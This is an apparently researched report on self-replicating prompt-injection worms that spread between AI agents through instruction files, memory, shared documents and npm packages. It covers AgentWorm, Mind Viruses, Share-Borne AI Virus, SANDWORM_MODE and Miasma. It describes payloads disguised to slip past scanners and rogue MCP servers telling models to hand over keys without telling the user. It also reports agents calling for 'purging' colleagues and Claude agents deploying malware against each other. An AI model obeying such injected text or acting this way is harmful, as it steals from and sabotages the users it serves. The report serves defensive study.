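| 0.84 | 5 | 97% | 58% | 81% |
| 0.63 | 5 | 96% | 51% | 76% |
| 0.40 | 5 | 95% | 37% | 67% |
| 0.40 | 1 | 85% | 0% | 29% |
| 0.40 | 0.2 | 33% | 0% | 7% |

Zhang and colleagues tested cleaning rates of 5% and 50%, and concluded that even aggressive cleaning cannot prevent infection across the ecosystem. With k = 5, this is true of both rates but not of cleaning in general, because in the same equations the worm disappears at a rate of 67% per cycle. At that rate, an infection lasts 1.5 cycles on average. If a cycle is a day, owners who check their files once a week will not clean them fast enough. A program that compares AGENTS.md with a clean copy before every session, and restores the clean copy if they differ, might clean them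 fast enough.

The assumed number of contacts per cycle, k, matters more than the differences between models. Zhang and colleagues call five contacts per cycle conservative, but they did not measure how often OpenClaw agents talk to one another. Many personal agents exchange messages mainly with their owners. If an agent contacted another only once in five cycles, cleaning 7% of infected agents per cycle would be enough to stop a worm with a 40% success rate.

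The equations also assume that every agent is equally likely to meet every other, whereas real agents meet in particular group chats. In a closed group of six, the worm can infect five more agents but cannot spread further until one of them joins another group. Such grouping slows an outbreak, though an agent that belongs to hundreds of busy channels could infect far more than five others. Cleaned agents may also be harder to infect a second time, since an owner who has just removed a worm has a reason to change the settings that let it in.

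The model's value for s understates the danger. It is the share of trials that passed all three checks, including the payload check, but a carrier spreads the worm without running the payload. Using the 55% of Kimi-K2.5 trials in which the agent passed on the worm raises the threshold from 67% to 73%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their test chats were unusually favorable to the worm in other respects. A real channel is full of other messages, and a person reading it might ask why one agent is telling another to edit its instructions.

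### Warnings in the agent's own instructions

The easiest defense is to add a warning to the agent's configuration files. Zhang and colleagues took three levels of warning from advice that OpenClaw users had published, and tested them on the original four models. The first level is a general instruction to be cautious with links and outside actions. The second adds that web pages, documents and other people's messages are data and never instructions. The third adds a rule against changing configuration files in response to such material.

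| Route | No warning | General caution | Outside text is data | Rule about configuration files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | 54% | 45% | 45% | 25% |
| Add-on package | 81% | 65% | 75% | 50% |
| Direct message | 59% | 55% | 40% | 35% |
| All routes | 65% | 55% | 53% | 37% |

The specific rule nearly halved the success rate, but more than a third of the attacks still worked. In the epidemic model with k = 5, that change lowers the cleaning threshold from 76% to 65%, which would not end an outbreak by itself. Zhang and colleagues found in the logs of failures that the warning and the worm's text were often in the same file. In those cases, the model gave both the same authority, then followed the worm's text because it was laid out as concrete, numbered steps.

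The second level did worse than the first against add-on packages, 75% to 65%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the worm's text already being inside a trusted file. Each figure comes from only 60 trials, so the difference may also be due to chance.

### Blocking commands and isolating tools

OpenClaw also has controls that work outside the model, so they apply no matter what text the model reads. One lets the owner limit shell commands, the typed instructions that operate a computer, to a permitted list, or turn the shell off. When Zhang and colleagues permitted only six commands that could just read or display information, no payload ran and the overall success rate fell to zero.

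The result was zero because a trial counted as a success only if it passed all three checks. The worm's text still reached AGENTS.md in 75% of trials, compared with 79% without the restriction on shell commands, and agents passed it on in 70%, compared with 76%. The restriction doesn't prevent changes to AGENTS.md because the agent edits that file with a separate file-writing tool. Infected agents could therefore spread the worm without running its payload. If an owner later relaxed the restriction, the payload could run at the next restart. A payload that needed no shell command could run immediately.

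Sandbox isolation stopped the worm. A sandbox runs the agent's tools inside a container, a closed-off environment with its own file system. When the agent edits AGENTS.md there, only the container's copy changes, so the harness starts the next session from clean instructions. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the worm's text never reached the real file, no payload ran after a restart, and no agent passed the worm on, whatever the route, payload or model. They ran only five trials per model for each combination, but more would probably have changed little, because the result depends on where the computer writes the file and not on how the model responds.

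Complete protection depends on the sandbox's settings. OpenClaw's *Workspace access* lists three access levels. By default, the tools can access only a separate workspace. The second level lets them read the real workspace but not change it. The third lets them write to the real workspace, so the worm could edit AGENTS.md much as it does without a sandbox. OpenClaw reduces the third level to read-only when a guest's role requires a sandbox, but an owner's sessions keep the access the owner configured.

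The owner also chooses which sessions to isolate. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* describes a mode that covers every session except the agent's main one. This mode would isolate a worm that arrives in a group chat, but not a hostile web page that the owner asks about in the main session. The harness always runs outside the sandbox, as do any commands the owner has exempted. The guide calls the sandbox "not a perfect security boundary".

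Zhang and colleagues describe the container as temporary, with the agent's changes disappearing when the session ends. OpenClaw's *Configuration*, a later reference to the program's settings, lists a default of one container and workspace per agent, which several sessions share. An altered copy of AGENTS.md could therefore outlast the session that produced it, but it would do harm only if the harness loaded that copy instead of the real file.

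The zero for spreading comes from tests in a new channel after a restart, so it doesn't cover every kind of spread. In the original conversation, the hostile message is still in the context, and an agent could repeat it to others without saving anything, as agents did in the Prompt Infection experiments.

Isolation makes the agent less useful to its owner. The default containers have no network connection, and an agent confined to a separate workspace cannot update its real instruction files, which some owners want it to do. *So, you want to run OpenClaw?*, advice for would-be users from the consultancy Thoughtworks, argues that no sandbox removes this trade-off. Owners can only choose what the agent may access, and therefore what they are prepared to lose.

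### The settings people publish

OpenClaw leaves the sandbox off unless the owner turns it on. In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues searched GitHub for OpenClaw settings files and found 104, of which 82 were usable. They reported that none of the 82 enabled the sandbox, three restricted commands, and 51 required authentication from anyone connecting to the agent. Authentication does not stop the worm, which arrives as text in a session that has already been authenticated.

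The count of zero may be too low. Zhang and colleagues report looking for a setting named "tools.sandbox", but in OpenClaw's reference, that heading contains only lists of tools that a sandboxed agent may or may not use. A different setting, "agents.defaults.sandbox.mode", turns the sandbox on, so a search limited to the first name would miss owners who had used the second. The researchers did get a sandbox running in their own tests, so the name in the paper may be shorthand, in which case the count could be right.

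The sample is small, and people who publish their settings may differ from those who don't. Only 14 of the 104 files came from active deployments, and 36 were backups of settings once in use. None of the 36 backups enabled the sandbox, but the true rate of sandbox use among similar owners could still be nearly 10%. Low use is to be expected, though, because the program ships with the sandbox off.

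Zhang and colleagues also examined 393 community templates for SOUL.md, the persona file. More than half (216) had no security instructions. The paper gives conflicting counts of templates with the strongest kind of warning, the rule about configuration files: fewer than five in one place and zero in another.

Owners neglect these protections partly because they are inconvenient. Zhang and colleagues found 14 complaints on GitHub about OpenClaw's system for approving commands. One owner spent 20 to 30 minutes a day on approvals and went back to an earlier version. Another report described a worse failure, in which permanently approving one harmless command also approved the whole shell. Zhang and colleagues recommend that OpenClaw turn the sandbox on by default, so that owners would have to choose to turn it off. They reported the weaknesses to OpenClaw's developers before submitting the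 paper and withheld the parts of the worm that would most help an attacker.

They propose two further changes they did not test. One would divide the model's context into a protected zone for the owner's instructions and an untrusted zone for messages. The other would require a security review, a publisher's signature and limited permissions for every add-on package.

### The repeat on Hermes Agent

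Zhang and colleagues adapted the worm to Hermes Agent, a program from Nous Research, to test whether the weakness was specific to OpenClaw. Hermes also loads instruction files into the model's context and installs skill packages. The attack is harder on Hermes because a scanner with more than 65 rules inspects each package during installation, and the harness loads a skill's full text only when the model requests it.

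The scanner blocked every package that contained the original payloads. Zhang and colleagues then rewrote the payloads to have equivalent effects without matching any of the scanner's rules, and all three passed without a warning. The instruction to spread was ordinary English and passed every time. Since the worm could no longer rely on running at startup, they placed it in a skill that looked useful, where it stayed inactive until a conversation led the model to open the skill.

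In 60 trials with Minimax-M2.5, the adapted worm succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 91% for the add-on route on OpenClaw. Loading skills on demand was one of two obstacles that reduced the worm's success, because in some conversations the model had no reason to open the infected skill.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability comes from the general design of such agents. The Hermes trial only partly supports that view, because it covered one model and one route, and because Hermes is close enough to OpenClaw in design to include a tool for importing OpenClaw agents. The researchers excluded the web route because Hermes refuses to open addresses on the local machine or a private network, where an isolated test has to host its pages. That rule would not stop an attacker with a page on the public internet.

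On OpenClaw, a changed hash of AGENTS.md would reveal the infection, but on Hermes the adapted worm's hostile text sits in an installed skill, and AGENTS.md can remain unchanged. A defender would therefore have to record hashes for the skill folders as well, though these would not expose a package that was hostile from the start.

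## Spread through shared files and documents in 2026 experiments

AgentWorm presented its text as setup steps for a configuration file. Two later studies tested other routes and reached different conclusions. In *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), agents persuaded each other to adopt an idea and save it in their files. The paper describes the risk as real but currently limited. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), the assistants never communicated with each other, and the attack spread through documents that their users exchanged. It reached 60% to 100% of the assistants in the study's largest simulations.

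### Ideas that agents pass on

Papadopoulos and colleagues define a mind virus as an idea or goal that spreads because the agents that adopt it pass it on to others. They evolved theirs by testing a batch of candidate texts, having the language model Kimi K2.5 rewrite the ones that spread best, and repeating this for up to about 14 rounds.

The first experiment placed six agents in a shared coding project. One agent had the idea in its system prompt and could only send messages. The other five had programming tasks and a shared folder, and each had a private memory file. At the end, the harness sent them a message that their context was about to disappear and gave them one last turn to save anything important. A separate model then read the memory files, and an agent counted as infected only if its notes clearly advocated the idea.

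Some of the ideas were harmless, such as a devotion to whales. Agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to this one by writing code to translate whale calls and planning to contact whale researchers, but they had no email to do so. Others were harmful, such as the supremacy of AI systems over people. That idea took hold among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among those running Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Infected Gemini agents often discussed converting or "purging" colleagues who had not joined, and some added commands to a startup file so that the message would reappear. Agents probed the network around the test machine in only one trial in 20.

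Most of the spread came directly from the first infected agent. When it could message only one other agent, which then had to persuade the rest, far fewer agents adopted the idea.

### Identity files and other files

The second experiment tested whether an idea could survive a long series of such handovers. Papadopoulos and colleagues connected agents in pairs, each on its own isolated machine, for ten turns apiece. The harness then wiped the conversation, so only what was in a file could last. Each newly infected agent met fresh agents in the next round.

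The researchers modeled the files on OpenClaw's. The harness loaded SOUL.md, the persona file, into the system prompt at every session, but the agent had to open MEMORY.md and any other file itself. The four payloads they tested made the agent create a file advertising a cryptocurrency, secretly alter Git so that it labeled the user's files, delete files from the user's home folder, or run an installer from an unknown source. They found versions of all four that spread on both Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

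| Where the agent saved the text | Share of infections | Next agent infected | Failed because the infected agent did not pass it on | Failed because the next agent did not adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Other files | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

An outbreak grows when each infected agent meets more than 1/p others, where p is the probability that it infects an agent it meets. For text in SOUL.md, p is 0.55, so two meetings are enough (1/0.55 ≈ 1.8), while for text in other files p is 0.17, so six are needed (1/0.17 ≈ 5.9). Agents that had saved the text in other files often overlooked or dismissed it in the next session and did not mention it to anyone.

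A hash check on SOUL.md would therefore detect most of these infections, and the ones it missed would spread poorly. A changed hash is harder to interpret for SOUL.md than for AGENTS.md, because the agent may have made a legitimate edit. Making the file read-only would probably slow an outbreak without the need to distinguish legitimate edits from tampering.

### Copies that change on the way

Ideologies tended to change as agents retold them. After several hops, a text about American dominance turned into advice about the Linux machines the agents ran on. The texts that kept their meaning usually included an instruction to copy them word for word.

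Papadopoulos and colleagues ran the four action payloads through 20 hops and compared the surviving copies with the originals. Copies of two payloads remained mostly identical, while copies of the other two drifted. In a follow-up test, some altered copies spread better than the originals. One successful change named a particular agent as the source and vouched for it. A scanner that relies on a list of known worm texts would stop recognizing a payload as it changed. The Virtual Donkey might still detect it, because it compares texts within a single hop, where they change little.

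The evolved texts also had a recognizable style, with frequent references to protocols, network nodes and the persistence of an agent's consciousness. Kimi's unevolved drafts used this language about as often, so most of it came from Kimi rather than from the evolution. Removing the language weakened the harmful ideologies more than the harmless ones, but some texts without it still spread, and a filter for the style would miss them.

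### Which models resisted

Sonnet 4.6 was immune in these tests. When the researchers put an action payload in Sonnet's SOUL.md, the model deleted the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro also resisted, though less firmly when its SOUL.md was blank. General capability did not predict resistance, since GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible to the action payloads as Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model.

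Harmful content usually spread less well. No harmful ideology spread on Haiku 4.5, and repeated attempts to evolve a text that stole passwords and keys failed on that model but had some success on Gemini 3 Flash. The payload that deleted a user's files did spread on Haiku 4.5, however, after Claude Code rewrote it to describe the files as rubbish left by a previous user, which made the harm harder for the model to recognize.

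Agents with a blank SOUL.md and nothing to do were the most susceptible. Those with programming tasks spread the text less, mainly because infected agents focused on their projects and didn't pass it on. When the harness described the conversation as part of a social network, the agents trusted each other less.

### A one-paragraph warning

Papadopoulos and colleagues then added a paragraph to SOUL.md warning that some agents carried self-spreading patterns of thought. It gave the example of a request to do something and also pass the request to the next agent, and told agents to refuse such requests. The action payloads then stopped spreading entirely. Some warned agents persuaded infected ones to remove the self-spreading text from their files.

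The researchers next evolved new texts to defeat the warning, using Haiku 4.5. In 15 rounds and more than 150 attempts, no text spread beyond the first new agent. In a few conversations, the warned agent performed the requested action but declined to pass it on. The best new text had a much less explicit request to spread, and it infected the first agent only about 5% of the time.

The warning is effective because it describes a request to be passed on, which these texts need in order to spread. An attacker can disguise the payload but cannot leave out that request. The strictest warning tested against AgentWorm did not mention such requests, and it still let more than a third of attacks through. That omission may explain the weaker result, but the models were also different, and no experiment has separated the two explanations. Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that a jailbreak might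 cause a model to ignore their warning.

### The search of Moltbook

Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for mind viruses outside the laboratory on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They started with 1.4 million posts made up to 18 March 2026 and removed a spam campaign for a crypto token, which left 0.7 million. A keyword search narrowed these to about 35,000, and Sonnet 4.6 classified about 2,000 of them, by some 400 authors, as attempts to start something like a mind virus. The researchers then searched for copies of each attempt by looking for its links and names, shared runs of ten words, and similar meaning.

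The most prominent attempt was an invitation for agents to post in a particular forum, copy the invitation into their posts and save the rule in memory. Seven coordinated accounts wrote most of the messages. Some other agents complied, but the forum fell quiet soon after the seven accounts stopped. Posts should have continued if the invitation had been spreading from agent to agent. A mock religion called Crustafarianism lasted a little longer. Its installer overwrote an agent's SOUL.md, but fewer than ten posts by other agents repeated the installation command, and human curiosity may explain some of the interest.

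The search found attempts to spread hostile text but no confirmed spread beyond one hop. It covered only public posts, so it would have missed an agent that saved a hostile text in its files or passed it on in a private message. The keywords also favored texts with explicit instructions to repeat them.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also tried to start an outbreak on a private imitation of Moltbook. They found posts that infected one agent, but that agent's own posts were too diluted to infect another. They had some success only when they added conventional malware, an installer that wrote the complete text into SOUL.md. Posts by agents infected this way persuaded about 60% of Gemini 3 Flash agents to run the installer too.

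### From a document to memory and back

The assistants in *Share-Borne AI Virus* had private memories and could not message each other.

1. Maya asks her assistant to summarize a report. The report contains a false preference, presented as a house style, with instructions to remember it and include it in future documents. The assistant saves both in MEMORY.md.
2. Some days later, Maya asks for a handover note on another subject. The assistant loads its memory and adds the preference and the instructions to the note.
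3. Maya sends the note to Ben, who asks his own assistant to read it. That assistant saves the text, and Ben's next document can carry it further.

In these experiments, people send all the files and documents. Morris II relied on a mail program that stored the hostile message automatically, but here the assistant has to choose to save the text and later has to reproduce it during an unrelated task.

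Part of the text can be lost at each step, so in the main version of the attack, the attacker runs an outside server. The assistant is instructed to upload every finished document to this server, which returns the document with a complete new copy of the attack. The assistant has to retain only the goal and a short instruction. The attacker also gets a copy of each uploaded file. Between 96% and 100% of infected assistants uploaded at least one document.

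### The 36 simulated groups

The researchers built 36 small worlds, six each for customer support, software engineering, healthcare operations, home life, social gatherings and personal productivity. Each world had 3 to 12 people, whose assistants ran on OpenClaw. The people read, wrote and edited files on a fixed schedule of 10 to 20 steps. One file in each world carried the attack. Every assistant in a world used the same model.

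For each model, an AI agent under human supervision developed the attack's wording on 12 other worlds. The researchers then changed only the goal, which ranged from a supposed fondness for Coca-Cola to repeatedly running software of the attacker's choice. The study counted an assistant as infected if it saved the goal, and separately counted those that also saved enough of the instructions to spread it.

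| Model | Assistants that saved the goal | Assistants that also saved the instructions | Runs that reached hop 2 | Runs that reached hop 4 | Test runs needed to develop the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 32% | 57% | 24% | 4,002 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 37% | 67% | 44% | 372 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 73% | 92% | 61% | 109 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 71% | 93% | 76% | 932 |

An assistant that read an infected document usually adopted the goal, 69% of the time on GPT-5.6 Luna and every time on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But only 18% to 55% of the documents that clean assistants read were infected, depending on the model. Infected assistants often left the infectious text out of what they wrote, which limited the spread more than readers' resistance did.

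The 60% to 80% figure for GPT-5.6 Luna comes from a separate test with three larger groups, each with 30 people, a schedule of up to 60 steps and three infected documents. It is therefore not directly comparable with the 38% in the smaller worlds. The researchers ran each model once per group. The attack reached 77% to 97% of assistants on Kimi-K2.6 and at least 90% on the other two models.

The longest chain had eight hops, but the paper is inconsistent about which model produced it. The abstract links the figure to GPT-5.6 Luna, and one part of the appendix gives the longest chains as three to eight hops for Luna and five to seven for Kimi-K2.6. Another part of the appendix traces the eight-hop chain to a Kimi-K2.6 run.

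Infected documents outlast the conversations that create them. In one DeepSeek-V4-Pro run, a single document directly infected 14 assistants over 41 steps. Those 14 and the assistants infected through them accounted for 22 of the run's 30 infections. Wiping every assistant's memory would not have ended that outbreak, because the next assistant to read the document would have been infected again. Hashes help as little with documents as with memory files, because a newly written document has no earlier version to compare it with. Screening the most widely read documents first would be more promising, since a fifth of the infected assistants caused 69% of the transmissions.

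### The attack without a server

A second version of the attack has no server, so the assistant must remember and reproduce all of it. In tests on DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 30 of the small worlds, this version infected 21% of assistants and reached a second hop in 30% of runs. Assistants that already held the attack in memory left it out of 32% of new documents at the first hop and about 65% at the second and third.

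The difference between these figures and the 57% to 93% for the server version may not be due to the server. The test without the server used a different model and a much smaller search for effective wording, and it counted an assistant as infected only if it had saved the instructions as well as the goal. The first infection was also much rarer, at 38% of runs compared with 78% or more, although the server plays no direct part in it because the assistant reads the first document before it uploads anything. Once the unaided attack had infected one assistant, the estimated chance that it would continue at each further hop was 73%, close to the 71% for GPT-5.6 Luna with the server.

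*Share-Borne AI Virus* argues that the assistant replicates the attack and the server only tidies the result. In the logs, assistants wrote the goal, the instruction and the upload command into a document before they contacted the server. The attack also spread without help, which partly supports this argument. Limiting an assistant's outgoing connections to approved addresses would prevent the uploads, along with the theft and new copies that depend on them, but it would not stop the assistant from copying the text by itself.

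### How far the two studies conflict

The studies' results differ less than their conclusions suggest. *Mind Viruses* reports a 55% chance of infection at one meeting, whereas *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports that 60% to 80% of a population was infected after dozens of steps. Infection rates per exposure are easier to compare. In *Mind Viruses*, agents with the text in SOUL.md passed it on in 77% of meetings and infected the next agent in 55% of meetings, so agents that received the text adopted it 71% of the time (55/77). The equivalent figure for GPT-5.6 Luna is 69%.

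Text outside SOUL.md rarely spread in one study, but in the other the whole outbreak spread through MEMORY.md. The results probably differ because of whether the harness loads the file automatically. Papadopoulos and colleagues wrote their own harness, in which the agent had to open MEMORY.md, whereas OpenClaw normally adds the file to the context itself.

No model appears in both main comparisons. The evidence that the risk is limited comes partly from Sonnet 4.6, and *Share-Borne AI Virus* tested no Claude model. The paper's highest infection rates came from GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which were far easier to infect than GPT-5.6 Luna. All the assistants in a group ran on the same model, and the researchers had tuned the attack to it. A real office with a mixture of assistants would be harder to infect with one text.

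The amount of searching may explain more of the difference. The attempt to defeat the warning paragraph tested about 150 texts, each in up to six short conversations, or roughly 900 conversations in all. On GPT-5.6 Luna, the success rate was still near zero after about 2,000 test runs, and reliable wording emerged only after 4,002. After a search as small as the first, researchers would probably have concluded that Luna was resistant. The longer search cost $199 in calls to Luna, not counting the AI agent that ran it. The same wording then worked for many goals, whereas Papadopoulos and colleagues evolved a new text for each goal and gave the expense as one reason for calling the threat limited. A search on Grok 4.6 reached a second hop in about 20% of runs before the researchers stopped it to save money, so its outcome is unknown.

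The studies largely agree on how harmful content affects spread. When the researchers replaced the mixed goals with ones that disabled security controls, leaked data or falsified records, the share of GPT-5.6 Luna runs that reached the fourth hop fell from 24% to 8%. The share of assistants infected on DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell only from 98% to 91%. The paper states that no measure rose for any model, but in its results the share of assistants that saved the spreading instructions rose from 71% to 89% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from 73% to 80% on GPT-OSS-120B.

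*Share-Borne AI Virus* did not test a warning paragraph. The warning covers the infected documents, since they contain instructions to copy themselves, but agents might not recognize these instructions because they look like a formatting rule in a colleague's file rather than a request from a strange agent. Testing the warning on these documents is the most useful experiment missing from the two studies.

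The researchers tested a different defense, a small classifier that examines what the assistant has saved in memory. It flagged all 104 infected memories in the main test and none of 104 ordinary ones. But it also wrongly flagged all 24 memories that contained legitimate instructions, such as a user's request to confirm the total before ordering. When the researchers instead asked the classifier whether an instruction seemed to come from someone other than the user, it wrongly flagged only 4 of the 24 and still caught every memory infected by the main attack. With the original question, it caught only one of five false beliefs stored without any instruction. Such beliefs cannot spread in this way, but they can still mislead the assistant that stores them.

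Both sets of simulations left out people who might intervene. The document study fixed every task in advance, so no user could notice an odd section at the end of a handover note and delete it. It is therefore uncertain how far the infection would spread in a real office, even with the models that were easy to infect.

### Hidden biases and agents with conflicting goals

Subliminal prompting biases a model toward an idea using text with no apparent connection to it, whereas the earlier attacks in this section all used readable instructions. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this bias spreads between agents by prompting one agent in a network of six and measuring the others' answers. The bias weakened as it spread but persisted throughout the network in both arrangements tested. The prompted agent may also have made the others less accurate on a multiple-choice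 test of truthfulness.

A content scanner would probably miss this kind of spread, because the messages need not mention the idea or ask anyone to repeat it. They would contain no request for the warning paragraph to identify, and might contain no copied passage for the Virtual Donkey to find. Infection would appear as a shift in the agents' answers, which a defender could measure only by comparing them with a record of earlier answers.

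Self-replication can also arise without an outside attacker. According to *Share-Borne AI Virus*, OpenAI has reported that prompt injections that copied themselves into emails, files and Slack messages emerged during adversarial training of its own models. They had no observed effect outside simulated tools.

In August 2026, Anthropic described a more aggressive case in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, a report on how agents behave in groups. Its researchers asked three copies of one Claude model to convert a shared Python program, each to a different programming language. The agents did not know about each other, according to *When AI Agents Clash*, a news account of the experiment. When their work kept changing, they took the interference for deliberate obstruction and began disabling rival accounts. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy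 Self-Replicating Malware* reports that they then deployed self-replicating malware against one another, and that Anthropic designed the test to mirror behavior it had already seen in real deployments.

Each agent in this conflict was doing a job its operator had assigned, with access its operator had granted. No hostile document or message started the conflict, so a filter on incoming text would not have detected it. A defender could find the changes the agents made, such as disabled accounts and unfamiliar programs, by comparing each machine with an earlier record of its accounts and files.

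## Malware found in use against coding agents and personal agents

Apart from the attempts on Moltbook, the outbreaks described so far took place in laboratories. In 2026, security companies found malicious software that searched for agents' files or changed agents' settings, both on public download sites and on victims' computers. Most of it was ordinary program code, which can work without getting a model to follow instructions.

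The extent of these attacks is harder to measure than a laboratory infection rate. Those who discover the attacks usually count infected packages or downloads, but automated systems make many of the downloads. Most discoverers also sell protection against such attacks, so they benefit from reporting large numbers. The code is better evidence, because rival companies can analyze the same package and check each other's findings.

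### How a package worm spreads

Programmers build most software from packages, ready-made pieces of code that they download from a public registry. The main registry for JavaScript is npm. Heaton (2026) points out in *The worm you catch by opening a file* that a business application typically includes hundreds of packages that nobody chose individually.

Suppose Lena maintains three npm packages. Her computer stores a token, a long password that lets her publish new versions.

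1. Lena installs a package that contains the worm. The worm's code runs during the installation, or later when her program loads the package.
2. The worm searches her files and settings for tokens.
3. It uses her npm token to list every package she can publish, adds itself to each one and releases new versions under her name.
4. Other programmers install those versions, often automatically because their projects accept minor updates. The worm then searches their computers for tokens.

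Let n be the number of packages a victim publishes, d the daily installations of each, t the number of days an infected version stays online, and q the share of installations on machines with a usable publishing token. Each victim then infects an average of

R = n × d × t × q

others. With three packages, 1,000 daily installations of each, six hours online and a token on one machine in 500, R is 3 × 1,000 × 0.25 × 0.002 = 1.5, and the outbreak grows. If the registry removes the infected versions after 15 minutes, R falls to about 0.06. The values are illustrative, but they show why fast removal can stop a package worm even if nobody has cleaned the infected machines.

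The best-known family of these worms is Shai-Hulud, which appeared in 2025. Researchers named it after the sandworms in the novel *Dune*.

### SANDWORM_MODE

In February 2026, Socket, a company that sells package scanning, reported a similar worm that also tampered with coding assistants, and named it SANDWORM_MODE after a setting in its code. Socket found at least 19 malicious npm packages, published under two aliases, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Shai-Hulud-Like Worm Targets Developers via npm and AI Tools*. According to Raj's *SANDWORM_MODE* (2026), some had names that closely resembled those of popular packages, including claude-code, Anthropic's coding agent. A programmer who mistyped the name of a popular package could install the worm.

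CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* (2026) traces the infection step by step. The package's visible code only unpacks hidden code, so a scanner that reads packages at publication finds little that is openly malicious. The unpacked code collects npm tokens, passwords and cryptocurrency keys, and sends out the cryptocurrency keys immediately. On a programmer's computer, it then waits 48 to 96 hours before decrypting the rest of the worm. On a build server, which tests and publishes software automatically, it does not wait, because such machines often exist only briefly.

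An analyst who runs the package for an hour would therefore miss most of what it does. The delay also separates the installation from the later damage in a company's logs, and the company may no longer have the installation records when the damage occurs. The second stage deletes its own file as soon as it runs, so a later scan has no file to hash.

The worm's second stage installs a rogue MCP server in a hidden folder with a harmless-sounding name and adds it to the settings of five assistants: Claude Code, Claude Desktop, Cursor, VS Code and Windsurf. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard that lets these assistants call tools offered by outside programs, called MCP servers. The rogue server's instructions tell the model to read login keys, cloud passwords and npm tokens and hand them over without informing the user.

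This is stored prompt injection of the kind Zha and Wang describe, with the instructions stored in the settings file. CrowdStrike does not report how often models complied with the injected instructions. But the worm does not depend on their compliance, because its own code also searches for API keys for nine model providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Comparing the settings file with a saved copy would reveal the new server, but programmers often add servers themselves. The worm also adds scripts to the template that Git copies into each new or cloned project. These scripts run whenever the programmer commits or pushes work, and removing the infected package and the rogue server would leave them in place.

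CrowdStrike also describes code that would erase the user's files if the worm could neither spread nor send out stolen data. The code overwrites each file before deleting it, which makes recovery difficult.

Socket's figure of 19 is the number of packages, and CrowdStrike's analysis does not give the number of infected machines. According to SC Media, Socket could not tell whether Shai-Hulud's creators or a copycat had written the worm.

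CrowdStrike, which sells software for monitoring computers, investigated 14 of the worm's behaviors. Nine produced a usable signal, and only two were distinctive enough to use in customer alerts. The successful detections looked for a JavaScript program using a file or command that few legitimate programs need. The others failed because normal work produces the same records. Build servers publish packages and upload code thousands of times a day, and coding assistants run commands and edit settings.

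CrowdStrike recommends building a baseline of normal tool servers, settings changes and model key use. Its published example of a successful alert came from an emulation of the worm, so it does not show how many real infections the alerts would catch.

### Miasma and project settings

The Miasma worm, a descendant of Shai-Hulud, appeared on June 1, 2026, in packages from the software company Red Hat. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud "Miasma"* counts 96 infected versions of 32 packages. Snyk found evidence that the attacker had taken over an employee's GitHub account and added code without review. SafeDep and Snyk sell tools for checking packages.

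Two days later, StepSecurity reported a second wave in dozens of packages from several maintainers. This version avoided the list of installation scripts that many scanners check. It used a different build file, which also makes npm run code during installation (Likhith, 2026, *Miasma npm Supply Chain Attack*).

Miasma could run again without another installation. Many editors and coding agents read settings from the project folder, and some of these settings can specify a command to run when the folder opens. According to SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code*, the worm put the same downloader into seven configuration files, one each for Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor, VS Code, and the package managers npm, Composer and Bundler. A programmer could start the worm by opening a copy of an infected project in one of those editors or agents.

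AgentWorm worked only if a model edited AGENTS.md and later followed the new instructions. Miasma's settings instead made the software around the model run a command directly. Neither a model that resists prompt injection nor a warning in the agent's instructions protects against this, because the command runs without the model's involvement.

Someone who had worked on the project before could see the altered settings in its version history. A programmer copying the project for the first time has no clean copy to compare it with, so they would do better to read the settings files before opening the folder.

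IT Pro's *Developers urged to remain vigilant amid continued Miasma malware risks* reports that Microsoft notified a "small number" of customers who might have downloaded the packages from the June attack, but that nobody knew the total number of downloads.

### Why valid provenance did not expose the infected packages

Every infected Red Hat release carried a valid provenance record. In July, Miasma reached AsyncAPI, a project that makes tools for describing how programs exchange messages, and every infected release there also carried a valid record.

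A thief with an ordinary npm token can publish a package from any computer. A newer system, trusted publishing, removes the need for a stored token. When an automated job on GitHub publishes a package, GitHub issues a short-lived, signed statement that identifies the job's repository and workflow (the file that lists the job's steps). The registry accepts the package if the statement matches the project's settings. The build also produces a signed provenance record that links the package to its source code and workflow.

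Microsoft (2026) reconstructed how the attacker got past this system at AsyncAPI. The project had a badly configured workflow that ran code from strangers' proposed changes. The attacker proposed a change whose code exposed the project bot's token. The attacker then used that token to add malicious code to branches (separate lines of versions within a repository) that the project published automatically. The official workflow built the infected packages, and npm accepted them. Prabhu (2026) notes in *Coordinated AsyncAPI Supply Chain Attack* that the attacker never needed to steal an npm token.

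| Check on an infected AsyncAPI package | Result |
|---|---|
| Has the package changed since the build? | No |
| Did the project's own workflow build it? | Yes |
| Did the source code come from the project's repository? | Yes |
| Did a maintainer approve the source code? | Provenance does not establish this |

The first three results were accurate. The attacker had changed the source code before the build, and provenance shows where a package was built, not whether its source code is safe.

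Other evidence did look suspicious. Semgrep's *Miasma v3 Hit 4 AsyncAPI Packages* (2026) found that the malicious change came from an author called "Your Name", a placeholder in an unconfigured copy of Git. Raj and Misal (2026) point out in *How Unprotected Release Branches Let Attackers Compromise AsyncAPI* that the changes were unsigned and the release branches were unprotected. Requiring a second maintainer to approve changes to those branches could have stopped the attack before the build.

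In the Red Hat case, npm checked the repository and the workflow's filename but not the branch. The attacker created temporary branches and replaced the workflow's contents but kept its trusted filename. Checking the branch would have blocked this method, but not the AsyncAPI attack, where the malicious code was on a real release branch.

Provenance still makes some attacks easier to detect. A package published from a thief's computer would lack the project's usual provenance record, so users could reject it. After an attack through the official workflow, investigators can use the record to find the exact change that introduced the malware.

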